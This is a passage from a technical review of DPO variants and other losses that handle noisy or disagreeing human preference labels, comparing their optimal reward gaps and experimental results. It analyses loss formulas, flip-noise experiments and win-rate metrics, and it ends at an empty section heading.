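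Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers annotators' true reliabilities when the policy already matches the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause it to treat wrong labels as correct. In a controlled test, they took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random noise, and RE-PO's estimates tracked the noise closely. On MultiPref, most annotators scored as reliable, but some had low scores. Carelessness and unusual taste would both produce low scores, so the scores alone are not enough to tell them apart.

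*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each label its own weight, from 1 (trusted) to 0 (reversed). It treats a fitted model's disagreement with a label as evidence that the label was flipped. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit, and a label loses weight only if the model contradicts it by a gap larger than a cut-off, which depends on the spread of gaps across the dataset. The method needs most labels to be reliable. Without its penalty on low weights, the model would fit the data equally well if all its preferences and all the weights were reversed. Starting from the DPO fit is meant to steer training to the right solution.

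The paper also proves a limit on detecting flips from a single label. If the true gap d is known and a flip is as likely as not, the best possible test of whether a label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 30% for a pair whose true preferences split seven to three and 1% for a 99-to-1 pair. Under a more realistic flip rate of 0.1, about four in five votes for the less popular response on a seven-to-three pair are genuine. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n labels requires gaps of order log n, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 labels, or near-total agreement on every pair. The method's consistency guarantee likewise assumes that preferences become more certain as the dataset grows, so it does not cover contested pairs.

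A minority vote contradicts the model in the same way as a mistake. These methods would be less likely to reverse the vote if the model had only a small gap between the two responses in contested pairs, because a mild contradiction leaves the weight at 1. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not have small gaps on those pairs. A DPO policy might, but anyone using these methods on human votes would need to check.

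*ROPO* also treats a label's conflict with the model as a sign of noise. Besides discarding high-loss pairs, it adds a term to the DPO loss. On its own, this term is minimized when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 1, however narrow the majority. The *ROPO* paper keeps some of the DPO loss partly because its softer preferences might avoid discrimination against minorities. But in the main experiments, the added term has 14 times the weight of the DPO loss. With that weighting, the optimum for a seven-to-three vote gives the majority's choice a probability of 95%, a gap of 3.0, even with all ten votes in the data.

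## Experiments with flipped labels and with real disagreement

In most tests of these losses, researchers start with preferences they treat as correct, reverse some of the labels, and measure how much worse the trained model becomes. They therefore know that every reversed label is an error. Few experiments use human votes, where researchers don't know which labels, if any, are errors.

### Random flips on film reviews

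In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues compared the losses on a task with a known reward. They took the first 20 tokens of film reviews from IMDb and generated four continuations of each with GPT-2 Large, a small language model. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the more positive review in each pair was the winner. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped each label with probability 0.4.

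All the methods used a penalty strength of 0.1. The table shows their mean rewards after 1,000 steps alongside the gap that would minimize each loss if the network pooled the pairs, assuming that cDPO and rDPO used the true flip rate.

| Loss | Mean reward | Target gap when 60% of labels are right | Factor on the reference odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | +∞ | no limit |
| rDPO | 0.99 | +∞ | no limit |
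| DPO | 0.88 | 0.41 | 58 |
| cDPO | 0.83 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| IPO | 0.82 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

The reported standard deviations (0.32 for DPO and 0.37 for cDPO) are almost exactly what they would be if every score were 0 or 1. A mean of 0.83 therefore probably reflects about one clearly negative review in six, rather than a slightly less positive score for every review.

The result confirms that rDPO can recover the clean-label outcome when its assumptions hold, and here they held unusually well. The classifier always ranked the more positive review higher, so all the disagreement was error. The filter had removed the pairs that were nearly tied. Sentiment alone decided every pair, which makes pooling easy, and training made only 1.6 passes over the data.

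The mean rewards also follow the target gaps closely. The task rewards positive reviews no matter how far the model moves from its reference policy, so a loss with a larger target gap has an advantage that may have little to do with handling label errors. A smaller β in DPO would also have let the model move further. Chowdhury and colleagues used one β throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

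A companion experiment suggests that penalty strength is not the whole explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same three treatments to the reward model in RLHF, and mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. Smoothing raised mean reward even though it shrinks the learned rewards, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger.

The scores also varied during training. DPO's mean reward was 0.93 at step 200, 0.72 at step 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onwards. That range is several times the final difference between DPO and cDPO, so the ranking of those two is less certain than rDPO's lead.

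### Dialogue data without added flips

For a second test, Chowdhury and colleagues used the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data and left its labels unchanged. They tried rDPO with four assumed flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and trained cDPO with the same value. A language model compared each policy's answers with the responses that annotators had chosen. The table gives the improvement in win rate over the starting model.

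| Loss | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO (ε = 0.1) | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO (ε = 0.1) | 24.3% | 51.2% |

This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the one with film reviews, but the comparison favours rDPO because only rDPO had its ε tuned. The methods again rank in the order of their target gaps. On close pairs, rDPO with β = 0.1 behaves much like DPO with β = 0.08, but the experiment did not include a DPO run with β = 0.08.

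The sample may also have been small. The three Llama-2-7b figures match 76/166, 65/166 and 85/166 to two decimals. If 166 is the sample size, rDPO's lead over DPO is nine wins, which is within sampling error. Each dialogue has only one label, so the experiment doesn't show how rDPO treated pairs on which annotators would have disagreed.

### Flips that depend on the content

rDPO's guarantee requires every label to have the same chance of being wrong. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when that fails. They modelled each pair's flip probability from features such as response length and reversed the pairs for which it exceeded 0.8. Pairs of certain kinds were therefore always wrong and the others always right, so no single ε described any of them.

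The experiments used Pythia-1B, a small open model, trained on UltraFeedback after the pairs with the smallest score differences were removed. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranks correctly. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained model's response better than the starting model's.

| Labels flipped | DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | cDPO accuracy | cDPO win rate | rDPO accuracy | rDPO win rate |
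|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 60.1 | 62.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 56.7 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 61.7 | 54.9 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 64.4 | 53.9 | 67.1 | 47.7 | 57.8 |

cDPO has a higher win rate than rDPO at every flip rate, the reverse of the order Chowdhury and colleagues found. rDPO leads on accuracy until 40% of the labels are wrong, when its accuracy falls below chance. At that rate, its weights depend most on the assumption that errors are spread evenly. If all the labels for one kind of pair are reversed, rDPO's correction pushes the model towards the wrong response harder than DPO does.

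Label flips also affect cDPO's accuracy much more than its win rate. As flips rise from 0% to 40%, its accuracy drops from 67.2 to 53.9, which means the model loses most of its ability to rank the test pairs. Its win rate with the judge barely changes.

On HH Golden, which pairs ordinary dialogue responses with better rewritten ones, the mismatch is reversed. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, but its win rate fell from 87.0 to 34.1, far below the starting model's level. At the same flip rate, rDPO had a win rate of 82.8 and cDPO 57.0. With 20% flipped, cDPO again beat rDPO, 62.3 to 53.6.

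None of DPO, cDPO and rDPO was consistently best with larger models either. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, their win rates were 56.1, 56.1 and 55.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 35.4, 34.6 and 36.7 for Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues' own method did much better (68.5 and 59.0), even though they limited its flip model to length features so that it wouldn't fully match the model that had generated the errors. But both the flip model and the error-generating model were logistic and used response length, and real annotation errors may not follow that pattern.

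*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) sets up a related test, with noise that depends on content and comes from several sources. Its baselines are DPO, IPO, rDPO and cDPO, but it gives IPO's target log-ratio gap as 1/(2β²) instead of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, that is 50 instead of 5. This may be a misprint, but if the code follows the printed formula, the baseline is much less restrained than IPO.

### How PLC-DPO sorts pairs

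The newer *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as clean, flipped or tied, and uses the model's own reward gap to set how much weight each possibility gets.

Let m be the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner. During training, the method keeps a running mean and standard deviation of m across pairs, and converts each gap into a standardised value

z = (m − running mean) / running standard deviation.

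Each possibility then gets a score, made up of a fixed starting value plus

- z/0.55 for clean
- −z/0.55 for flipped
- −|z|/1.15 for tied.

These constants are the default settings. A softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, which gives a clean weight c, a flipped weight f and a tie weight t. The weight c multiplies the DPO loss for the recorded label, f multiplies the DPO loss for the opposite label, and t multiplies log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest when the gap m is zero.

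Training uses plain DPO for the first 7% of steps, because early gaps carry little information. It then blends the new loss with the DPO loss, and the new loss counts for more when one of the three weights is clearly larger than the other two.

With equal starting values, a pair whose gap is one standard deviation above the mean gets a clean weight of 0.91, and a pair one standard deviation below gets a flipped weight of 0.91. A gap below the mean may still be positive. If the mean gap is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 counts mostly as flipped, although the model gives its recorded label a probability of 62%. A contested pair should have a smaller gap than a clear one, so this rule can treat a correctly learned weak preference as an error. Cho and colleagues don't list their starting values, and values that favour the clean state would weaken the effect.

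The tie weight has a similar quirk. It peaks when a pair's gap equals the running mean, not when the gap is zero.

For fixed weights, the new loss has a simple optimum. When m is positive, the tie loss is identical to the loss for the opposite label, so the derivative of the whole loss is σ(m) − c. If c is above one half, the gap settles where

σ(m*) = c.

The clean weight therefore acts as a soft label produced by the model itself. A pair with c = 0.7 has a target gap of 0.85 whether the remaining 0.3 is flipped weight or tie weight. The split between flipped and tie weight matters mainly when no possibility has more than half the weight, in which case the gap settles at zero.

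### Results for cDPO, and an unidentified "rDPO"

Cho and colleagues first trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and scored them on seven benchmarks. A reward model compared each method's responses with those of a DPO model trained on the same data, so a 50% win rate means the method performed as well as DPO.

Over the 21 results, cDPO averaged 46.1% and beat DPO three times. PLC-DPO averaged 59.0%. This is the only part of the study that includes cDPO, and Cho and colleagues don't report its ε.

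A method labelled "rDPO" averaged 48.7%, but it may not be robust DPO. The paper cites Park and colleagues' 2024 work for this baseline, which is about separating length from quality in DPO, a different problem. It cites Chowdhury and colleagues elsewhere, as an example of a robust loss. The appendix gives neither a flip rate nor a length penalty for "rDPO", so the settings don't show which method was used.

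The abbreviation "rDPO" is ambiguous in other work too. *DARC* (2026) uses it to describe a method that optimises against uncertainty about an unknown probability that each label is right, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate. Until we know which method the baseline in *PLC-DPO* uses, its scores are not evidence for or against robust DPO.

The same doubt affects the broader comparison, which covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, and "rDPO" came second at 55.5%. That second place depends on HH Golden, where "rDPO" averaged 78.9%, compared with 47.1% on the other 42 combinations. The 57 figures for each method are also not fully independent, because they come from only ten trained models.

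To test flipped labels, Cho and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in a random 5% to 30% of pairs. The table shows win rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B against DPO trained on clean labels, measured on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark.

| Labels flipped | "rDPO" | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.4 | 55.6 | 66.9 |
| 10% | 46.9 | 55.0 | 65.6 |
| 20% | 35.0 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 26.9 | 56.9 | 61.9 |

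The decline is a serious failure if "rDPO" is Chowdhury and colleagues' method, which was designed for exactly this kind of noise, but unremarkable if "rDPO" is a length-regularised loss with no noise correction. The rise in PLC-DPO's score when the flip rate goes from 10% to 20% is more likely due to the small benchmark than to any benefit from wrong labels.

A separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model used a fairer baseline, DPO trained on the same flipped labels. On the Nectar dataset, PLC-DPO's average win rate against this baseline rose from 50.0% with no added flips to 72.3% with 30% of labels flipped, while rDPO's stayed at about 48%. So PLC-DPO helps when many labels are flipped at random, and on this dataset it performs about as well as DPO when they aren't.

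### Single runs and a reward model as judge

Most of these figures come from single training runs, but Cho and colleagues repeated a few with three random seeds. As a baseline, DPO models from the three seeds averaged 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 46.9% on UltraFeedback and 41.3% on Vicuna against one fixed DPO model.

A DPO model therefore appears to lose to another DPO model by a few points when only the seed differs. cDPO's average of 46.1% is within that range. The deficit was similar for all three base models, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the data don't establish that smoothing made the models worse. PLC-DPO scored 59.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 66.3% on Vicuna, and both advantages are larger than the variation between seeds.

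The win rates also depend on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the reward model as judge, PLC-DPO's win rate for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 61.4% to 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.9% to 61.3% on Vicuna. Claude judged responses to only the first 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, so the two AlpacaEval 2 figures aren't strictly comparable.

On UltraFeedback pairs without added flips, the same reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and PLC-DPO's flipped weight predicted these disagreements fairly well (AUROC 0.78). Cho and colleagues present this as external support for the method. But it also means that PLC-DPO tends to reverse labels its judge would reverse, so some of the gain in win rate may come from matching the judge's preferences.

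### Equal pairs and split human votes

Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, and chose the recorded winner at random. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 points with no such pairs to 18.5 points at 30%. RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, went from 3.2 points behind DPO to 1.6 points ahead.

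The tie weight doesn't seem to be the main reason. A PLC-DPO model trained on unmodified data gave the equal pairs an average tie weight of 0.094, against 0.084 for the others. The average flipped weight differed much more, at 0.194 for the equal pairs and 0.127 for the others. Removing the tie state lowered the method's average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%. Splitting a pair's weight between clean and flipped produces a soft label, so the method can weaken a preference without using the tie state.

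The test on human disagreement uses the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref. Cho and colleagues scored the pairs with a model trained on other data and compared the average tie weight in three groups.

| Votes | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The average is about 11% higher for divergent pairs than for unanimous ones, and about 23% higher for mostly tied pairs, which is the expected order. With thousands of pairs per group, these differences are very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻¹⁵). The paper reports the 11% increase as −1.6%, which contradicts its own averages.

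The effect on training would be tiny. The average clean weight on unmodified UltraFeedback pairs was 0.79, which corresponds to a target gap of 1.32. If a divergent pair has 0.01 more tie weight and 0.01 less clean weight, its target falls only to 1.27, whereas a seven-to-three split supports a gap of 0.85. The blend with ordinary DPO reduces the effect further.

So the model's reward gaps contain some information about human disagreement, but far too little to identify which pairs are contested. Even on pairs that most annotators called a tie, the method puts 90% of its weight on a definite winner. The experiment also measures a weight assigned by an existing model, so it doesn't test whether training on split votes with PLC-DPO, or with any of the other losses, gives contested pairs the right gaps.

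*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has labels from several annotators, to compare DPO with a version that estimates the reliability of each label. The comparison tests whether those estimates help, but not how cDPO, rDPO and IPO would rank on the same votes. Cao and colleagues report that their correction generally improves IPO as well as DPO, so identifying doubtful labels is still useful with IPO's bounded target.

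### What each kind of noise tests

The experiments with random flips test whether a loss can find the majority's choice when the minority is always wrong. In human votes, the minority may be right about its own preferences, and finding only the majority's choice is then a fault.

The next table applies the earlier formulas to four cases. The first two have the same recorded votes and, for each loss, the same targets. The last two come from one dataset in which half the pairs split 70–30 and half split 99–1. A tenth of the dataset's labels are flipped, all on 70–30 pairs.

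| Case | Recorded share for A | Right gap | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, 40% of labels flipped (ε = 0.4) | 0.60 | +∞ | 0.41 | 0.08 | +∞ |
| Tastes split 60–40, no errors (ε = 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.08 | +∞ |
| 70–30 pairs, a fifth of labels flipped (ε = 0.1) | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 99–1 pairs, no errors (ε = 0.1) | 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 2.11 | none |

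The IMDb experiment flips labels uniformly, and rDPO is the only one of the three losses with the right target for such flips. When annotators really disagree, rDPO has the worst target of the three, because it treats all of the minority's votes as mistakes. A loss that ignores every minority would do very well on uniform flips, so a good score there is no evidence that a loss suits contested pairs.

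When errors fall mainly on close pairs, rDPO's single correction is too small for the 70–30 pairs, where the errors are, and leaves the loss with no finite optimum on the 99–1 pairs, which have no errors. Annotators probably make more mistakes when two responses are hard to compare, so this case may be more realistic than uniform flips. But Chowdhury and colleagues and Xu and colleagues removed the closest pairs before adding noise. This gave them reliable labels to flip, and also removed many of the pairs on which the losses' assumptions matter most.

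In PLC-DPO's diagnostics, how well the method detected wrong labels depended heavily on which pairs had them. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the method's flipped weight separated the wrong labels from the rest with an AUROC of 0.73. When Cho and colleagues instead flipped 20% of labels on what they call hard pairs, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. With 5% flipped on hard pairs, it was 0.29, which means the method tended to treat the wrong labels as more trustworthy than the untouched ones.

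### Why win rate does not measure reward gaps

Almost all of these experiments report win rate, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses. Overconfident optimization concerns the size of the reward gap, which barely affects win rate once the policy strongly favors one response.

Suppose the two necklace responses are the only possible ones, the reference policy produces each half the time, and the trained policy competes against the reference. One judge reflects the population and picks A over B 70% of the time. Another always picks A, the majority's choice. When both policies give the same response, the trained policy gets half a win.

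| Trained policy | How often it produces A | Win rate, population judge | Win rate, majority judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap 3, β = 0.1 | almost 100% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Reward gap 0.85, β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| IPO's target for the full vote, τ = 0.1 | 88% | 57.6% | 69.0% |
| Same mix as the population | 70% | 54.0% | 60.0% |

The policy with a gap of 3 is badly overconfident and the one with a gap of 0.85 matches the votes exactly, but no benchmark of realistic size could distinguish them. Both judges also score a policy that never produces the minority's choice higher than one that produces it 30% of the time. A loss that preserves some of the minority's responses can have a lower win rate for that reason alone.

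Ranking accuracy is no substitute, because it also ignores the size of the reward gap. Xu and colleagues' cDPO results show that win rate can stay level while accuracy falls nearly to chance, so neither measure can replace the other.

A direct test would train each loss on pairs with several votes, then compare its predicted vote shares with the votes on new pairs. Each loss needs its own conversion from the gap to a predicted share of recorded votes:

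- DPO: σ(m)
- cDPO: (σ(m) − ε)/(1 − 2ε)
- rDPO: ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)
- IPO: ½ + m.

Ten votes on a single pair are too few to show whether a model's prediction is overconfident. If the population splits 70–30, the vote share has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Averaging over a thousand pairs with similar predictions reduces the error to about half a point, which is small enough to detect even modest overconfidence.

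## Losses that take the vote split as their target

cDPO and rDPO adjust the recorded winner by an assumed error rate. A developer who has the votes can train on the vote share itself, so that the three dissenting votes on the necklace pair help to determine how large its gap should be.

### Cross-entropy on the vote share

The most direct method uses each pair's vote share q as a soft label in the DPO loss. The optimal gap is then log(q/(1 − q)), or 0.85 for the necklace pair, which is the same as when plain DPO trains on every vote separately. The two methods differ only in that training on separate votes gives a pair with ten votes ten times the weight of a pair with one, while soft labels weight all pairs equally.

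Soft-label DPO is cDPO with a separate smoothing value ε for each pair. If the majority chose A, ε is the minority's share of the vote, which is 0.3 for the necklace pair, 0.01 for a 99-to-1 pair and 0 for a unanimous one.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether uniform smoothing can replace real vote shares. The model classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each of the 3,113 items had labels from 100 annotators. When the model was trained on vote shares, the correlation between its uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64. With five strengths of smoothing, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than with majority labels. The heaviest smoothing fitted the most ambiguous third of items slightly better than vote shares did, but its error on the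 clearest third was more than twice as large. The items were not preference pairs, but the same limitation applies to cDPO, because a single ε carries no information about which pairs are contested.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares soft labels with majority labels on human preference votes, although it trained reward models rather than DPO policies. Trained on HelpSteer3, the soft-label models were slightly more accurate on both test benchmarks. Trained on MultiPref, they were less accurate on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but more accurate on PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%). When the researchers used the MultiPref reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning, performance soon deteriorated with the majority-label model, but they report no such decline with the soft-label model.

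### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the vote share differently. It replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^q · π(B)^(1−q), and swaps the weights for the loser. After taking logarithms, the two averages differ by 2q − 1 times the original gap, so the loss becomes

loss = −log σ((2q − 1) · m).

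At q = 0.5 the factor is zero and the loss is log 2 at every gap, so an evenly split pair has no effect on training and the other pairs determine its gap. Soft-label DPO instead holds m at zero on such pairs, which preserves the reference policy's odds, whatever they are. The researchers wrongly say that it forces the two probabilities to be equal, and they consider it an advantage that their loss avoids these updates, which they see as unnecessary. But if training on other pairs has taught the model to favour short answers, an even vote is useful evidence against applying that preference here, and geometric averaging ignores it.

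At q = 0.7 the loss is −log σ(0.4m), which keeps falling as the gap m grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The next table compares the pushes on the necklace pair.

| Reward gap m | DPO, majority label | Soft-label DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.07 |

Geometric averaging starts with the same push as soft-label DPO, but its push never reverses. Once the gap exceeds about 2, geometric averaging pushes harder than DPO trained on the majority label. If the network memorises the pair, plain gradient descent with β = 1 brings the gap to 12.6 under geometric averaging and 6.9 under majority-label DPO by a training time of 1,000. The vote share affects how fast the gap grows but does not limit it.

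The same paper reports better results for geometric averaging than for soft-label DPO. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and measured how often a judge preferred its responses to those of the larger PaLM 2-L. The experiments included Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film.

| Dataset | DPO | Soft-label DPO | Geometric averaging |
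|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, only soft labels below 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Soft-label DPO did worst where most labels were far from certain, yet on average it was best at predicting which response was labelled as preferable. The researchers call this an objective mismatch and illustrate it with a synthetic problem of 100 actions. Soft-label DPO learns the reward accurately in this problem, but its policy still has its highest peak at low-reward actions because those were common in the data. However, their policy formula corresponds to a penalty of β = 1, and with an accurate reward it gives the correct optimum for that penalty. A smaller β would have moved the policy towards high-reward actions without distorting the reward gaps.

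The soft labels also came from a model, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L, rather than from people. They were based on the probabilities it gave to the answers "(1)" and "(2)", and the same model judged the results. Such a label measures one model's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who would choose the same answer.

### DPO with an offset

A vote share says how many people prefer A but not how much they prefer it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add the strength of the preference to the loss:

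loss = −log σ(m − Δ).

The offset Δ increases with the difference between the two responses' scores. If each response's reward has random noise of the kind that produces the Bradley–Terry model, σ(m) is the probability that the winner's noisy reward is higher than the loser's, and σ(m − Δ) is the probability that it is higher by more than Δ. With Δ = 0, the loss is ordinary DPO.

In their main experiments, the offset is the logarithm of the score difference d. The loss then simplifies to

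loss = log(1 + d · e^(−m)),

which pushes the gap up with strength d/(d + e^m). At the start of training, the push is 0.09 for a score difference of 0.1, 0.5 for a difference of 1 and 0.86 for a difference of 6. Nearly tied pairs therefore have little influence. The optimal gap is still infinite for any pair with a one-sided label, so strength determines how hard the loss pushes and not where the gap settles.

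Amini and colleagues tested the method on summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. On 100 prompts, the offset model beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. With so few prompts, only the 62% is clearly above chance. The results were stronger on sentiment and toxicity, where a classifier supplied exact scores. For most dataset sizes, the offset models had all the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the reference policy. The method needs ratings of preference strength, which many datasets lack. Amini and colleagues also acknowledge that the right scale for the offset may depend on the task.

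### Margins with a learned scale

Khorasani and colleagues combine a strength margin with a scale that varies by prompt. Write M for the margin, which is proportional to the strength label (1, 2 or 3), and s for the prompt's scale. Their two losses are

advantage-only: −log σ(m/s − M)

whole-residual: −log σ((m − M)/s).

With M = 1 and s = 2, the argument of the advantage-only loss becomes positive only when the gap exceeds 2. The threshold for the whole-residual loss is still 1, but that loss is less sensitive to a shortfall. Both losses keep decreasing as the gap grows past these thresholds, so the optimal gap for one-sided labels is still infinite.

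To learn the scale, they first train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and record each policy's gaps on the remaining fifth. A small network then predicts a scale between ½ and 2 from features of the prompt. Gaps below the margin push the predicted scale up, and gaps above the margin push it down. They keep this network fixed during the final training run.

The best results come from a third version, which applies the whole-residual loss to log-ratios averaged over the tokens in each response. The table gives win rates against DPO on HelpSteer3 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B.

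| Version | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margin and scale, advantage-only | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Margin and scale, whole-residual | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margin and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margin, scale (whole-residual) and length normalisation | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On the 800 prompts, adding the scale gains one point with the plain whole-residual loss and almost nine with the length-normalised version. Khorasani and colleagues offer a possible reason, proving that two prompts with identical margins can get different scales just because response lengths vary more on one of them, and that length normalisation removes this effect. Without normalisation, the network may partly be learning about length.

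The 65.3% is the safer figure, because the researchers selected the model during evaluation on the 400 prompts. Both figures come from a single training seed, with a reward model as judge. With GPT-4.1 as judge on AlpacaEval, the method also had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, at 21.6% against 16.4%. The auxiliary policies require extra computation, and the researchers did not fully retune the baselines. One baseline, β-DPO, won only 8.7% of comparisons and produced responses more than twice as long as DPO's, which suggests that its settings were poor.

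The method also doesn't use individual votes. HelpSteer3's aggregation rule can drop dissenting scores, so a contested pair may get the same margin as a unanimous one. The scale could compensate for this if it measured annotators' noise, but Khorasani and colleagues caution that it may equally reflect a hard task or errors in the auxiliary policies.

### DPO-PRO and errors in the soft label

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, return to vote shares but don't assume that they are exact. Their method, DPO-PRO, considers every probability p close to the recorded share q,

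(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

and trains on whichever one gives the model the highest loss. The developer chooses ρ, which sets how far p may be from q. If the model currently favours A, the worst case is the lowest allowed p, or q − √(ρq(1 − q)). If the model favours B, it is the highest.

Kim and colleagues show that this equals soft-label DPO plus a penalty on the model's confidence. The two possible labels have losses that differ by exactly |m|, so unless p reaches 0 or 1 the penalty is

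√(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|.

It is heaviest for even votes and vanishes for unanimous ones. For a majority in favour of A, the optimum satisfies

σ(m*) = q − √(ρq(1 − q)),

provided that the right-hand side is above one half. Otherwise the optimal gap is exactly zero.

| Vote share q | Soft-label DPO's gap | DPO-PRO's gap (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
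| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 1 | +∞ | +∞ |

The standard error of a share q of n human votes is √(q(1 − q)/n), so setting ρ = 1/n allows for one standard error. With ten votes, ρ is 0.1, and the gap stays at zero for any split closer than about 65 to 35.

The allowance disappears when a small panel is unanimous, which is when its votes can mislead most. Three matching votes, or a single label, give q = 1, a penalty of zero and an infinite target. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a single label for A then has a target of 1.42, compared with 2.20 under cDPO.

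They justify the method by arguing that human preferences remain noisy no matter how much data a developer collects, and they count both subjectivity and inconsistency as noise. But if the necklace votes reflect taste and the panel is very large, 0.7 is already accurate and a gap of 0.22 understates the majority's preference.

The penalty is also an odd way to handle random label flips. Kim and colleagues simulate such flips in UltraFeedback. The flips move every preference towards one half, and DPO-PRO moves it further in the same direction. If the true share is 0.9 and a fifth of preferences are flipped, the recorded share is 0.74. The true gap is 2.20, but soft-label DPO gives 1.05 and DPO-PRO gives 0.41 at ρ = 0.1. The researchers report that DPO-PRO is more robust to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants, but recovering the original gaps can't be the reason. *Preference Robustness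 for DPO with Applications to Public Health* reports the same advantage in tests that include a maternal health programme run by the non-profit ARMMAN.

### Disagreement as spread

In all these losses, disagreement can affect only the gap or the push on it, because DPO gives each response a single implicit reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives each response an average reward r and a spread s, and predicts

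P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A vote of seven to three could mean a difference of 0.74 between responses with a spread of 1 each, or a difference of 2.22 between responses with a spread of 3 each. A contested pair can therefore keep a large difference in average reward. This is a reward model and not a DPO loss, so the developer still needs reinforcement learning or another step to improve the language model.

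As with the noise scale in the Bradley–Terry model, votes alone can't separate the average quality from its spread. The researchers therefore add two labels per response, one recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and similar responses exceed the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. The average is then 1, and the low threshold is one spread below it, so the spread is 2.

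With threshold labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% for the soft-label Bradley–Terry model to between 78.4% and 82.1% on MultiPref. A model with a spread but no threshold labels reached only 73.2%. Part of the gain may come from the extra supervision, since the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models used as judges. The labels were also made by applying cut-offs to a single automated score, so a spread fitted to them may not measure disagreement among people.

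The spread lets developers rank responses by a cautious estimate, the average minus a multiple of the spread. When the researchers used this estimate to pick the best of several responses, it gave better results than less cautious estimates, according to a separate reward model. But if the spread reflects differences in taste, this rule penalizes responses that some people love and others dislike.

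### Agreement and intensity

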